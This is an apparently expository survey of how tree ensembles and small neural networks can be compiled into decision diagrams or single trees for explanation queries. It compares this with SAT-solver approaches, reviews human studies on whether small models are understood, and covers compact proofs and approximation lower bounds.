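The circuit is compact, but it isn't tractable. In the hollyhock example, one and-gate combines x1 ∨ x2 with x1 ∧ x3 ∧ x4. Both contain x1, so the result isn't a DNNF circuit. A fast translation from forests into a tractable format would make NP-hard queries easy, so the problem isn't specific to this method.

The second stage runs the same sorting network on decision diagrams. Each tree is already a diagram, and each comparator takes two diagrams and produces one for their "or" and one for their "and". The program follows both diagrams down from their roots together and stops wherever the output is settled. It records the values fixed along the path so that it never repeats a test with a known answer, and it reuses results for pairs of nodes it has already combined. The final diagram for the hollyhock has six nodes.

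For yes/no features, the result is a free diagram. Ji and Darwiche have no useful bound on the time needed to combine such diagrams, and any exponential growth happens in this step.

Once the diagram exists, the program can extract what Ji and Darwiche call the complete reason for a decision, in time proportional to the diagram's size. This formula uses only the input's own feature values and covers all the decision's sufficient reasons at once. For the input 1111, it is x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (x3 ∧ x4)). The minimum change can be computed from the formula. Each feature counts as 1, an "and" takes the smallest value among its parts, and an "or" adds them, because making an "or" false requires making every part false. So x3 ∧ x4 gives 1, the "or" gives 1 + 1 = 2, and the whole formula gives 1, since flipping x1 alone changes the decision.

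### Measured sizes and times

Ji and Darwiche tested the method on 19 public datasets with 4 to 34 features and 2 to 7 classes. No tree was deeper than four. The table gives seven of the results. The circuit and diagram columns are averages per class, and the last column is the average time to list every sufficient reason for one decision.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Nodes in forest | Nodes in circuit | Nodes in diagrams | Time to build diagrams | Time to list reasons |
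|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 9 | 100 | 2,830 | 2,355 | 39 | 1 s | 0.0001 s |
| banknote | 4 | 100 | 1,996 | 3,080 | 1,783 | 14 s | 0.0001 s |
| shuttle | 9 | 50 | 1,294 | 9,987 | 29,637 | 126 s | 0.0015 s |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,092 | 9,407 | 293,176 | 2,228 s | 0.03 s |
| twonorm | 20 | 10 | 310 | 299 | 195,235 | 74 s | 3 s |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 270 | 288 | 581,795 | 455 s | 77 s |
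| wine | 13 | 25 | 403 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 s | 1.3 s |

The diagram for threeOf9 is far smaller than the forest, but this case is easy because nine yes/no features allow only 512 possible inputs. The number of features limits the method more than the number of trees does. Seven of the 19 datasets have more than ten features, and on six of those the forests had at most 25 trees. Ji and Darwiche report no failed runs, but on five datasets they used smaller forests for the diagrams than for the plain circuits, for example 10 trees instead of 15 on twonorm.

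Translating the thyroid forest's three classes took about 6,700 seconds. If a solver needed one second per patient on the original forest, the time saved by using the translation would equal the time spent producing it after almost 6,900 patients. For the banknote forest, the same assumption gives 29 banknotes.

Listing all sufficient reasons took less than 0.04 seconds per decision on 13 datasets. The ionosphere forest was the slowest because its decisions had 761 sufficient reasons on average. A decision can have many sufficient reasons even when the model is in a tractable format. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) found an image of a handwritten digit for which a single decision tree had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. They show that it is still quick to find the features that appear in all of these reasons, or in at least one.

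Earlier compilers also produced diagrams. *Large Random Forests* (2019) describes how to combine a forest into one algebraic decision diagram, which is an ordered diagram whose leaves can hold values other than yes and no. The paper claims compact results for thousands of trees, but in later measurements, one such diagram for 15 trees on a dataset with 21 features had 33.9 million nodes.

Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen (2025), in *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees*, start from the simple method of attaching each tree to the leaves of the ones before it. They limit the growth in size mainly by reusing identical subtrees, skipping tests whose answer is already known (if x is below 3, it is also below 5), and stopping once the remaining trees can't change the majority. They report that their method is more than ten times faster than using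 algebraic diagrams, with results "only slightly larger". Ji and Darwiche put the average increase in size at a factor of three.

Ji and Darwiche call their method significantly more efficient than both, but that claim is about the plain circuits. The results for their tractable diagrams are mixed. For 100 trees on the banknote data, the tractable diagrams have about 3,600 nodes in total, compared with 57,066 for the algebraic diagram. For 25 trees on the wine data, they have 7.7 million nodes, compared with 9.1 million, but took 158 minutes to build, compared with 42, though the times were measured on different machines.

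### Rebuilding a forest as one tree

In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) sought the smallest single decision tree equivalent to a forest. Finding this tree is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a proposed tree is equivalent to the forest.

Their program collects all the thresholds in the forest, which divide the input space into boxes where the forest's output is constant. A region is a block of neighbouring boxes, and the best tree for a region consists of one split and the best trees for the two regions it creates. The program therefore finds the best trees for small regions first and stores them. With nine thresholds on each of eight features there are about 84 trillion regions, but bounds on the depth of the best tree let the program skip most of them.

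Vidal and colleagues tested forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each, after dividing the numerical features into ten ranges.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Leaves in forest | Leaves in smallest equivalent tree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 210 | 7 | 56 | 215 | 6 s |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 9 | 61 | 890 | 1,381 s |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 54 | 170 | 18 s |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 12 | 47 | 37 | 0.1 s |
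| FICO | 10,459 | 17 | 47 | 39 | 0.2 s |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 17,898 | 8 | 43 | 12 | 0.01 s |

On the three largest datasets, the equivalent tree has fewer leaves than the forest it replaces. In a separate test on the FICO data, Vidal and colleagues found that the program ran faster when they trained the forest on more records, which they explain by noting that the trees then vary less and have fewer distinct thresholds. The running time grew exponentially with the number of features but depended much less on the number of trees, which they varied from 3 to 20.

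They also wrote a faster version that still guarantees equivalence but not the smallest size. Its trees had about 20% more leaves on average, and it took less than a minute on a dataset with 130,000 records and 50 features. Compilers have since converted forests of 100 slightly deeper trees, but into diagrams with shared nodes rather than single trees. According to *PACE* (2026), a paper on compressing ensembles, an exact single tree can still be very large in practice.

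Even when a forest translates exactly into a small tree, supporters of small models can argue for training a small tree directly. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a program that searches for the tree with the lowest sum of training error and size penalty. It guarantees a sum no higher than that of any tree translated from the forest it uses as a guide. On the COMPAS data, the ten-tree forest and its 37-leaf equivalent are right for 66.0% of people, about as many as the short rule lists that CORELS found, so exact translation preserves no meaningful advantage in accuracy there.

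### Networks and Bayesian classifiers

Compilation of trained classifiers began with Bayesian network classifiers, which calculate the probability of each class from a graph of how the features depend on one another. In 2018 Shih, Choi and Darwiche compiled such classifiers into ordered diagrams and used the diagrams to find sufficient reasons and minimum changes. The simplest kind of Bayesian network classifier, naive Bayes, treats the features as independent within each class. With yes/no features it is equivalent to a linear unit, so a method for compiling one also compiles the other.

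In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) extended this to threshold networks. They turned each unit into an ordered diagram, connected the diagrams in the same way as the units, and compiled the result into a sentential decision diagram, a type of DNNF circuit that also allows fast counting.

Their test case was a small convolutional network, which applies the same few weights to many patches of an image. It distinguished handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, with 98.74% test accuracy. There are 2^256 possible images, but the compiled diagram had only 5,900 nodes. For one image of a zero, three white pixels were a sufficient reason, so the network still classified the image as a zero when Shi and colleagues filled in the other 253 pixels to look like a one.

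They then trained two networks to tell ones from twos, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Changing the first network's answer took an average of 11.77 pixel flips over all possible images, and changing the second's took 3.62. The diagram makes it feasible to compute these averages, which requires counting over the whole input space. But most possible images look nothing like digits, and on the test images the averages were closer, at 4.47 and 2.61.

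Weights with many digits can make exact translation infeasible. An ordered diagram for a linear unit must track the running total, so for whole-number weights its size is at most proportional to the number of inputs times the sum of the weights and the threshold. Shi and colleagues trained single units on all 256 pixels and then rounded the weights, so the translation is exact only for the rounded units. Two digits were enough for 98.6% accuracy, but with five digits all ten runs ran out of memory.

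Binarized networks avoid large weights. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that a unit with weights of +1 and −1 only has to count how many of its inputs match its weights. Decision diagrams can represent such counts compactly, and the resulting program measures a network's robustness by counting inputs to the network.

### Asking a solver instead

The rival approach leaves the model as it is and answers each query with a SAT solver, a program that searches for variable values that satisfy a CNF formula. Take the three-tree hollyhock forest and the input 1111. To check whether x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 are a sufficient reason, a program writes the forest as a CNF formula with extra variables for the votes, fixes x1 and x2, and runs the solver to look for an input with at most one yes vote. No such input exists, so the two values are sufficient. If the program fixes only x1,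 the solver finds a counterexample such as 1000. One solver call per feature is enough to find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) prove in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* that finding even one such reason for a forest is hard for D^P, a complexity class that contains both NP and coNP. But they report that their program handles forests of the sizes common in practice, and that in the vast majority of cases it significantly outperforms heuristic methods, which offer no guarantee.

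In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) draws on results like these to reject the view that NP-hard problems are infeasible at large scale, since SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. He also questions the practical value of optimal sparse models, because even a path through a decision tree can contain many redundant features. He sees less reason to look for a small tree if a solver can explain an accurate forest.

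Weighted votes require a solver that can also maximize a sum. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six boosted trees that identify three species of iris. For a flower with a petal length of 1.4 cm, the setosa trees total 0.723 regardless of the other measurements. The versicolor trees can total at most 0.641, and the virginica total stays below zero. Petal length alone is therefore a sufficient reason for "setosa". Izza and colleagues use the same encoding for random forests and boosted trees, and they extend the approach to audit queries, such as whether a sensitive attribute can ever change a forest's decision.

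Ji and Darwiche accept that solvers can handle more trees than their compiler can. Compilation is better when a query involves counting, or when someone wants many answers about the same model. A SAT solver looks for one input at a time, so it doesn't directly give an approval rate or an average number of flips. Approximate counting programs are a compromise, and Shi and colleagues cite one that handled networks for images of 10 by 10 pixels, compared with 16 by 16 for their exact method. A solver's running time also isn't guaranteed, and a single hard query may take too long to be practical.

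### Trained models and worst cases

In these experiments, translating a trained forest into a single tree increases its size far less than the general bound allows. Attaching trees to one another's leaves, as *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) also does, can turn ten trees with eight leaves each into one tree with about a billion leaves. But the largest average that Vidal and colleagues report for their smallest trees is 890 leaves.

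One likely reason is that trained ensembles contain a lot of repetition, unlike ensembles built to prove lower bounds. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) presents a method that removes whole trees from a boosted ensemble and reweights the rest, with a guarantee that no prediction changes on any input. In its experiments, boosted ensembles often shrank considerably.

But the evidence covers only a narrow range of models. The forests in both studies had trees of depth three or four. Scikit-learn, a widely used library, trains 100 trees with no depth limit by default, and neither study translated forests like that. The depth limit also undermines the claim that one can train for accuracy first. Breiman gave the best possible rule for Twonorm, an artificial dataset. The rule checks whether the sum of 20 features is positive, and it is right 97.7% of the time. The ten-tree forest that Ji and Darwiche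 compiled was right 89.2% of the time, and its diagrams still had almost 200,000 nodes per class. A linear unit can express the better rule with 20 weights.

Much of the translated trees' size comes from requiring them to be exact. Vidal and colleagues removed from their trees every split that had no training cases on one side. The average number of leaves fell from 567 to 33, while average accuracy on new data went from 80.4% to 80.3%. The smaller trees are no longer exact translations, because their predictions can differ from the forest's on inputs unlike any in the training data. Some of those inputs combine features that can't occur together, but others may describe real people who weren't represented in the data.

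## The case that small size is not the same as being understood

A model can be small and quick to query without anyone knowing how it decides, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim otherwise. For example, a bank that translates a forest exactly into a single decision tree may end up with 890 leaves, the largest average that Vidal and colleagues report. A program can quickly answer all nine of Audemard and colleagues' queries on that tree, but a loan officer who has to read it may understand it no better than the forest it replaced.

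### Simulation, meaningful parts and training

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that people use the word "interpretable" for several properties. A person can simulate a model if they can take an input and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, like a tree node that tests whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150. Algorithmic transparency is about how the model is trained. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but deep networks have no such guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still sorts its models by these distinctions, and it limits the depth of ordinary decision trees so that people can simulate them.

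Size mainly affects simulation, where it can mean the size of the whole model or the number of steps needed to follow one input through it. Lipton points out that, for a tree, the first may grow much faster than the second. The smallest tree for the majority of 21 features has 705,432 leaves, but no path has more than 21 tests. An applicant could check a single refusal by hand, although nobody could take in the whole tree.

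A threshold unit, which is a very small neural network, can express the same function as "at least 11 of the 21 features are 1", and it is far easier to understand than the tree. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable. A deep tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with very many features can be less transparent than a compact network.

Even a model that is easy to simulate can mislead a reader who interprets its parts. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. People in those groups may be more likely to get vaccinated, so without these features vaccination can appear to raise the risk, even to a reader who can calculate every prediction correctly.

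The features also need a meaning. *What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate requirement from simplicity. Its example is a spam filter, which might use the sender's domain or the raw bits of the email file. A user would learn nothing from a short rule about the 4,017th bit. Similarly, renaming the hollyhock's four features "pixel 1" to "pixel 4" wouldn't change the size of any representation or the difficulty of any query, but nobody could then say what the rule was about.

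Size still matters despite this objection. *Re-interpreting rules interpretability* (2023) reports that supposedly interpretable rule models are often unintelligible in practice because they are too large and complex. Lipton argues that a model's format alone doesn't determine whether it is interpretable. A short rule list like the one CORELS found is readable partly because everyone knows what age and prior offences are.

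### What slows readers down

Experiments with people have had mixed results on whether smaller models are easier to understand. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) tested several formats for credit scoring on inexperienced users. The users preferred decision tables, which are grids that list combinations of conditions with the outcome for each, and were more accurate with them than with the other formats. They were less accurate and less confident with larger representations. However, other studies have found that larger models are sometimes easier to interpret.

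Comparing whole formats changes many things at once. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) kept to one format, a set of if-then rules, and varied its features separately. They wrote the rules by hand about the food preferences and medical treatment of aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, but analysed only the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't pause for too long.

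In three tasks, participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a given recommendation against the rules, and decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict on a recommendation. Going from two rules to ten added about 10 seconds to the time participants took to answer correctly. Going from one newly defined concept to five added about 20 seconds, or roughly six seconds per concept. Repeating the same condition in more rules had no significant effect.

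In an experiment by Lage and colleagues, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a name for a recurring condition than when they spelled the condition out each time. The researchers had expected names to save time. Decision diagrams and circuits save space in much the same way, by reusing parts, so they may also be slower to read than longer descriptions. But each named concept appeared only twice, so naming it saved little text. Lage and colleagues also suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, which better highlighting might fix.

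None of these variations significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. But people made more mistakes when they had to judge the effect of a change than when they predicted a recommendation, and they took between 9 and 21 seconds longer. A computer can judge the effect of a change by running the model twice, so a question can be trivial to compute and still be hard for people. The longest rule set had only ten lines plus any definitions, so these results don't show how people would cope with hundreds.

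### Visible models and missed mistakes

A bank might want its staff to understand a model so that they can overrule it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether simple, visible models help with this. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. In the main comparison, some used a model with two features and others used one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the other half saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception, so that only the presentation differed.

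In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model ($350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot) were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Everyone would have done better on average by accepting the predictions.

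One of the unusual apartments had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model added over a million dollars for bathrooms alone and overestimated the price. Surprisingly, people who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with all the prices divided by ten to match typical American ones.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran two more experiments to find the cause. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made their corrections worse. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again led to worse estimates among people who got no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who did. The researchers conclude that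 the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment's odd features.

These experiments used laypeople and a single linear model, so the result may not hold for trained loan officers or for decision trees. Still, the people who could best predict the two-feature model's output were no better at noticing its errors, so being able to simulate a model does not guarantee being better at catching its mistakes. The visible weights did help the researchers, who read them before the model was used, saw that it valued bathrooms too highly, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to test this. Participants had the model on screen for every decision, but this did not help them.

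### Shorter rules and belief

A person may also follow a rule perfectly without believing it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) calls a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes applying it, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered days is easy to apply, but nobody would believe it.

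Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people accept shorter rules more readily. They used learning programs to generate pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and poisonous mushrooms. The two rules in a pair covered a similar number of cases, but one usually had more conditions. Across five experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments about which rule seemed more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The experiments found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules, and in two of the four domains people weakly preferred longer ones.

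They relate this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a vaguer one, although adding a detail can never raise the probability. The participants could not easily check whether the rules were true, so their preferences measure how persuasive the rules were rather than how well participants understood them. The result still matters for programs that search for short rule lists. Penalizing length helps prevent overfitting and saves readers a few seconds per decision, but it doesn't necessarily produce the explanation an applicant will find most convincing.

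Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, compare explanations based on examples, features, rules and counterfactuals. They note that people with a high need for cognition, roughly a taste for effortful thinking, can reach different decisions from people with a low one. A fixed limit on the number of rules is therefore unlikely to suit everyone.

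### Understanding measured by the length of a proof

Supporters of size as a measure can reply that the experiments measured the wrong thing. Someone who understands how a model works should be able to show, without trying every input, that it works, and the length of that argument may be a better measure of understanding than the length of the model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models.

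They trained 151 very small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The inputs and outputs were therefore not limited to yes and no. Each network has a single attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. On average, the networks are right for 99.92% of inputs.

Gross and colleagues examined the parameters and worked out how the networks do this. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it gives weight to. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 41 times as much weight as 37. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

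A proof in this study has two parts. The first is a computation that takes a network's weights and produces a percentage. The second is a mathematical argument that this percentage can never exceed the network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. The proof's length is approximately the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, and the table gives averages for four of them.

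| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Check pairs of numbers and assume the worst about the rest | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 34.9% | 2^13 |

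The first strategy runs the network on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 inputs and requires no understanding. The second relies on attention taking a weighted average. Take the input 12, 7, 40, 25, whose largest number is 40. If the network is right on every input that ends in 25 and is made up of 40, 25 and at most one of 12 and 7, it must also be right on this one. The second strategy cuts the number of operations by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

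The third strategy also uses the finding that large numbers get most of the attention. It assumes the worst case among the numbers well below the largest, instead of checking each possible third number separately. This makes the proof about 16 times shorter again, but the pessimistic assumptions reduce the guarantee to 70.2%.

The last two rows show how much a better argument can improve a guarantee. Suppose a network's margin of safety is the sum of two parts, both of which depend on a number y. The first part is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, and the second is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, so the sum is always 10. A crude proof takes the minimum of each part separately and gets 0 + 0 = 0, as if y could have both values at once. The better proof moves the average effect of y from the second part into the first before taking the minimums, which gives 10. In the actual proofs, the second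 part also depends on another number, and the better proof adds up only the small variation that this number causes. This change doubles the guarantee for about the same number of operations because it uses knowledge of which parts of the network vary with which inputs.

Gross and colleagues also measure understanding separately from proof length. Their "unexplained dimensions" are the numbers one would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. Without any understanding, one would have to list 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, which is 2^30 numbers. Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, though they call this correlation only suggestive.

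The quality of the understanding also affects how good a proof's guarantee is. Some of the short proofs replace the full table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest in the table. Proofs of the same length give better guarantees for networks where the pattern is more dominant.

### The limits of short proofs

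All 151 networks have the same number of weights, so their size can't explain the differences between the proofs. Knowing how the weights work together shortens a proof. This supports a link between understanding and brevity, but in the proof about the model rather than in the model itself.

It also shows that a correct explanation may yield only a weak guarantee. "It attends to the largest number and copies it" is a good summary of a network that is almost always right, yet the proofs that rely on it most heavily guarantee about 70% accuracy at best in the published table. The missing 30 points come from small irregularities in the weights rather than actual errors, because the proof must allow for those irregularities doing as much harm as possible.

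These assumptions weaken the guarantee more as they accumulate. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. A one-layer network with a task this simple is a favourable case, and they acknowledge that even there the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

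A short proof also doesn't guarantee that a person understands the network. People read the mathematical argument and trust the computer with the two million arithmetic operations, as they do when they use a SAT solver.

### Readers and auditors

Size does limit what people can read. Reading the majority tree at one leaf per second would take more than eight days. A proof that every equivalent tree is at least this large therefore rules out understanding the function by reading a tree, but it doesn't rule out understanding it by reading the threshold unit. A person can follow a model exactly only if it is small in some format. The apartment experiments show that small size isn't enough for the person to use the model well, since a formula with two features is about as small as a model can be.

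An auditor may be able to use a program to answer a question about a model without reading the model. For example, the auditor may want to know whether an applicant's sex can ever change a bank's decision. If it can, the program can return two applicants who differ only in sex and receive different decisions, and the auditor can confirm this by running the model on both. If it can't, the auditor has to rely on the program that did the search. The model's size doesn't matter in either case, provided that the query is tractable or a solver can handle it. For this purpose, the results on queries and translations don't depend on evidence from psychology.

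However, an audit query helps only if someone thinks to ask it. Lipton describes a model from Caruana and colleagues that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have endangered them. A query about whether asthma can ever lower the predicted risk would have exposed the problem. A doctor reading a short list of weights could have noticed it without suspecting anything beforehand, and could also have explained it. No query could have explained it, because the model had no information about treatment.

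## Whether approximate translation avoids the growth in size

Most of an exact translation's size can come from handling inputs that rarely occur, as Vidal and colleagues found when they pruned their translated trees. The pruned trees are surrogates, which are simpler models that agree with the original on most inputs. Accepting a few errors does not always avoid the exponential gaps between model classes, because some functions take almost as much space to approximate as to represent exactly.

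### Parity and comparison

Allowing errors hardly reduces the size of a decision tree for parity. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, and one path ends without testing x7. The inputs that reach its leaf come in pairs that differ only in x7. The two inputs in a pair have opposite parities but get the same output, so the leaf is wrong on exactly half the inputs that reach it. A leaf can do better only if its path tests all n features, and then only one input reaches it.

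Let F be the number of leaves whose paths test every feature. The other 2^n − F inputs reach leaves that are wrong half the time, so the tree's error is at least

(2^n − F) / (2 · 2^n).

For the error to be at most e, F must be at least

(1 − 2e) · 2^n.

With 20 features and 10% error, this comes to about 839,000 leaves, compared with 1,048,576 for the exact tree, so allowing the error saves at most a fifth of the leaves. Even a tree that is wrong on 49% of inputs needs more than 20,000 leaves.

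An exact tree needs at least 2^30 leaves, more than a billion, to decide whether the first of two 30-digit binary numbers is larger, a task with 60 features. When the two numbers are equal, the output is no, but changing any 0 in the first number to a 1 would make it yes, and so would changing any 1 in the second to a 0. The path for that input must test all of those digits, so it tests at least one digit at each of the 30 positions. Two different pairs of equal numbers therefore can't share a leaf, and there are 2^30 such pairs.

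A tree that compares only the first six digits, and outputs no if they all match, has 158 leaves. The first six digits match for one input in 64, and the tree is wrong on about half of those inputs, so its total error is below 0.8%. Later digits rarely affect the comparison, whereas every feature affects the parity of every input.

When features are numerical, an approximate translation can also be much smaller than an exact one. No finite tree exactly reproduces the linear unit that outputs yes when x1 + x2 is at least 1. But a tree that cuts the range of x1 into 25 equal strips and tests x2 once in each has 50 leaves and is wrong on 1% of points spread evenly over the unit square.

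These error rates depend on which inputs are likely. If someone compares only numbers whose first six digits match, the 158-leaf tree always outputs no and is wrong about half the time. The staircase is also often wrong if most points lie close to the line.

### Shallow trees for every distribution

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, 2024) ask when a shallow tree is accurate enough whatever the distribution of inputs. They start with a concept, meaning any yes/no function on any set of inputs, and a family of simple tests the tree may use. They measure a tree's complexity by its depth, the largest number of tests on any path. The family must have bounded VC dimension, which means there is a limit on how many points its tests can divide in every possible way. Exactly one of three cases then holds for each concept and family.

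**The concept is not approximable.** For some distribution and some level of accuracy, no tree of any depth is accurate enough. For example, suppose the concept is whether a point in the plane lies inside a disk, and the tests use only the horizontal coordinate. No tree can distinguish the centre of the disk from a point outside the disk directly above it. If each of these two points comes up half the time, every tree has an error of 50%.

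**The concept is approximable but not interpretable.** For any distribution and any desired accuracy, some tree reaches that accuracy, but no function f guarantees that depth f(e) is enough for error e under every distribution, even if the guarantee only has to hold for small errors. Bressan and colleagues put the disk in this category when the tests can use any straight line, because inputs concentrated near the circle should require more and more lines.

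Bressan and colleagues use a simpler example to prove that this case occurs. The inputs are whole numbers, the concept is "not zero", and each test asks whether the input equals one particular positive number. Suppose 0 comes up half the time and the numbers from 1 to n share the other half equally. On a path where every answer is "no", each test rules out at most one number, and the leaf must give all the remaining numbers the same output as 0. Keeping the error to at most e, where e is below one half, therefore requires a depth of at least (1 − 2e) · n. For 10% error, that is 800 tests when n is 1,000 and 800,000 when n is a million. By mixing infinitely many such distributions, they build a single distribution that rules out any proposed f.

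**The concept is uniformly interpretable at constant depth.** One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy. The disk is an example if no input falls between radius 1 and radius 1.1. A regular octagon whose sides touch the disk has its corners at radius 1.08, so eight straight-line tests, one per side, classify every possible input correctly.

If the depth needed can be bounded in terms of the permitted error e, the theorem shows that one constant bound works for every e, so the depth doesn't have to keep growing as e shrinks. The proof uses boosting, which combines many weak models into a strong one. When a bound exists, trees of some fixed depth d do better than chance by a fixed margin under every distribution. A majority vote among a fixed number r of these trees is then correct on any finite sample. Attaching the trees to one another's leaves gives a single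 tree of depth at most r · d, which is also accurate on the whole distribution if the sample is large enough. For families of unbounded VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues prove only that the depth grows at most in proportion to log(1/e).

This classification doesn't measure how size grows with the number of features. With n yes/no features, every function is uniformly interpretable, because a tree of depth n computes it exactly. Parity of 20 features therefore counts as uniformly interpretable, with a depth of 20, although even a tree with 10% error needs 839,000 leaves. Bressan and colleagues also set aside how hard it is to find the shallow trees.

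### Approximate circuits

Parity has a small decision diagram, so its approximate trees might be large only because a tree's branches can't rejoin. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2020) shows that other functions need large approximations even in a much more succinct format, deterministic DNNF circuits. Determinism means that no input makes both sides of an or-gate true, which lets a program count the positive inputs by adding the counts for the two sides.

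A weak e-approximation disagrees with the original model on at most a fraction e of all inputs. A strong e-approximation limits the number of disagreements to e times the number of inputs the original classifies as positive. The difference matters when positives are rare. If a fraud detector flags one transaction in 1,000, a model that never flags anything is a weak approximation with an error of 0.1%. Its error by the strong measure is 100%, because it misses every positive.

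De Colnet and Mengel prove that, for every e below one half, some functions have no weak e-approximation by a deterministic DNNF circuit of less than exponential size. Their proof divides the circuit's positive inputs into at most as many blocks as the circuit has gates. Each block is an "and" of two conditions on separate groups of features, with at least a third of the features in each group. For the functions in the proof, every block contains either few inputs or nearly as many negatives of the original function as positives. Each block therefore improves the approximation very little, so a good approximation needs exponentially many blocks.

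Other functions are easy to approximate weakly but not strongly. De Colnet and Mengel use functions that output yes only if an input passes many parity checks, each on a different set of features. With 20 independent checks, about one input in a million passes them all, so a function that always outputs no is an excellent weak approximation. But they prove that strong approximations require circuits of exponential size.

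Some linear units need exponentially large ordered diagrams if the translation must be exact. But De Colnet and Mengel also cite Gopalan and colleagues, who showed in 2011 that linear units have strong approximations whose size is polynomial in n and 1/e. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues could compile linear units once they had rounded the weights. All these circuit results concern yes/no features, and the size bounds assume that every input is equally likely.

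### Explanations shorter than the model

Each of these bounds applies to a particular format. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) seeks a limit for all formats by measuring a function's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. It proves that if an explanation is simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant, the two must differ on at least one input. If they agreed everywhere, the explanation's short program would also compute the model, contradicting the model's higher complexity. The argument works for any kind of input or output. For a yes/no output, the worst-case error is as large as possible, because the explanation gives the opposite answer on some input.

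The theorem holds even if the explanation is wrong on only one input in a billion. It also concerns the complexity of the function, not the size of the model as written. The exact tree for the parity of 20 features is enormous, but a one-line program computes the same function, so a short and perfectly accurate explanation exists. Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The theorem alone can't support that claim, since an error that rare is negligible for most purposes.

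### Training a tree on a model's outputs

None of these proofs shows whether the models people train have small surrogates. To make a surrogate, a developer usually collects inputs, records the model's output for each, and trains a small tree on those outputs instead of the true labels. The developer can create as many training cases as needed, because the model labels them. Craven and Shavlik extracted trees from neural networks this way in 1995.

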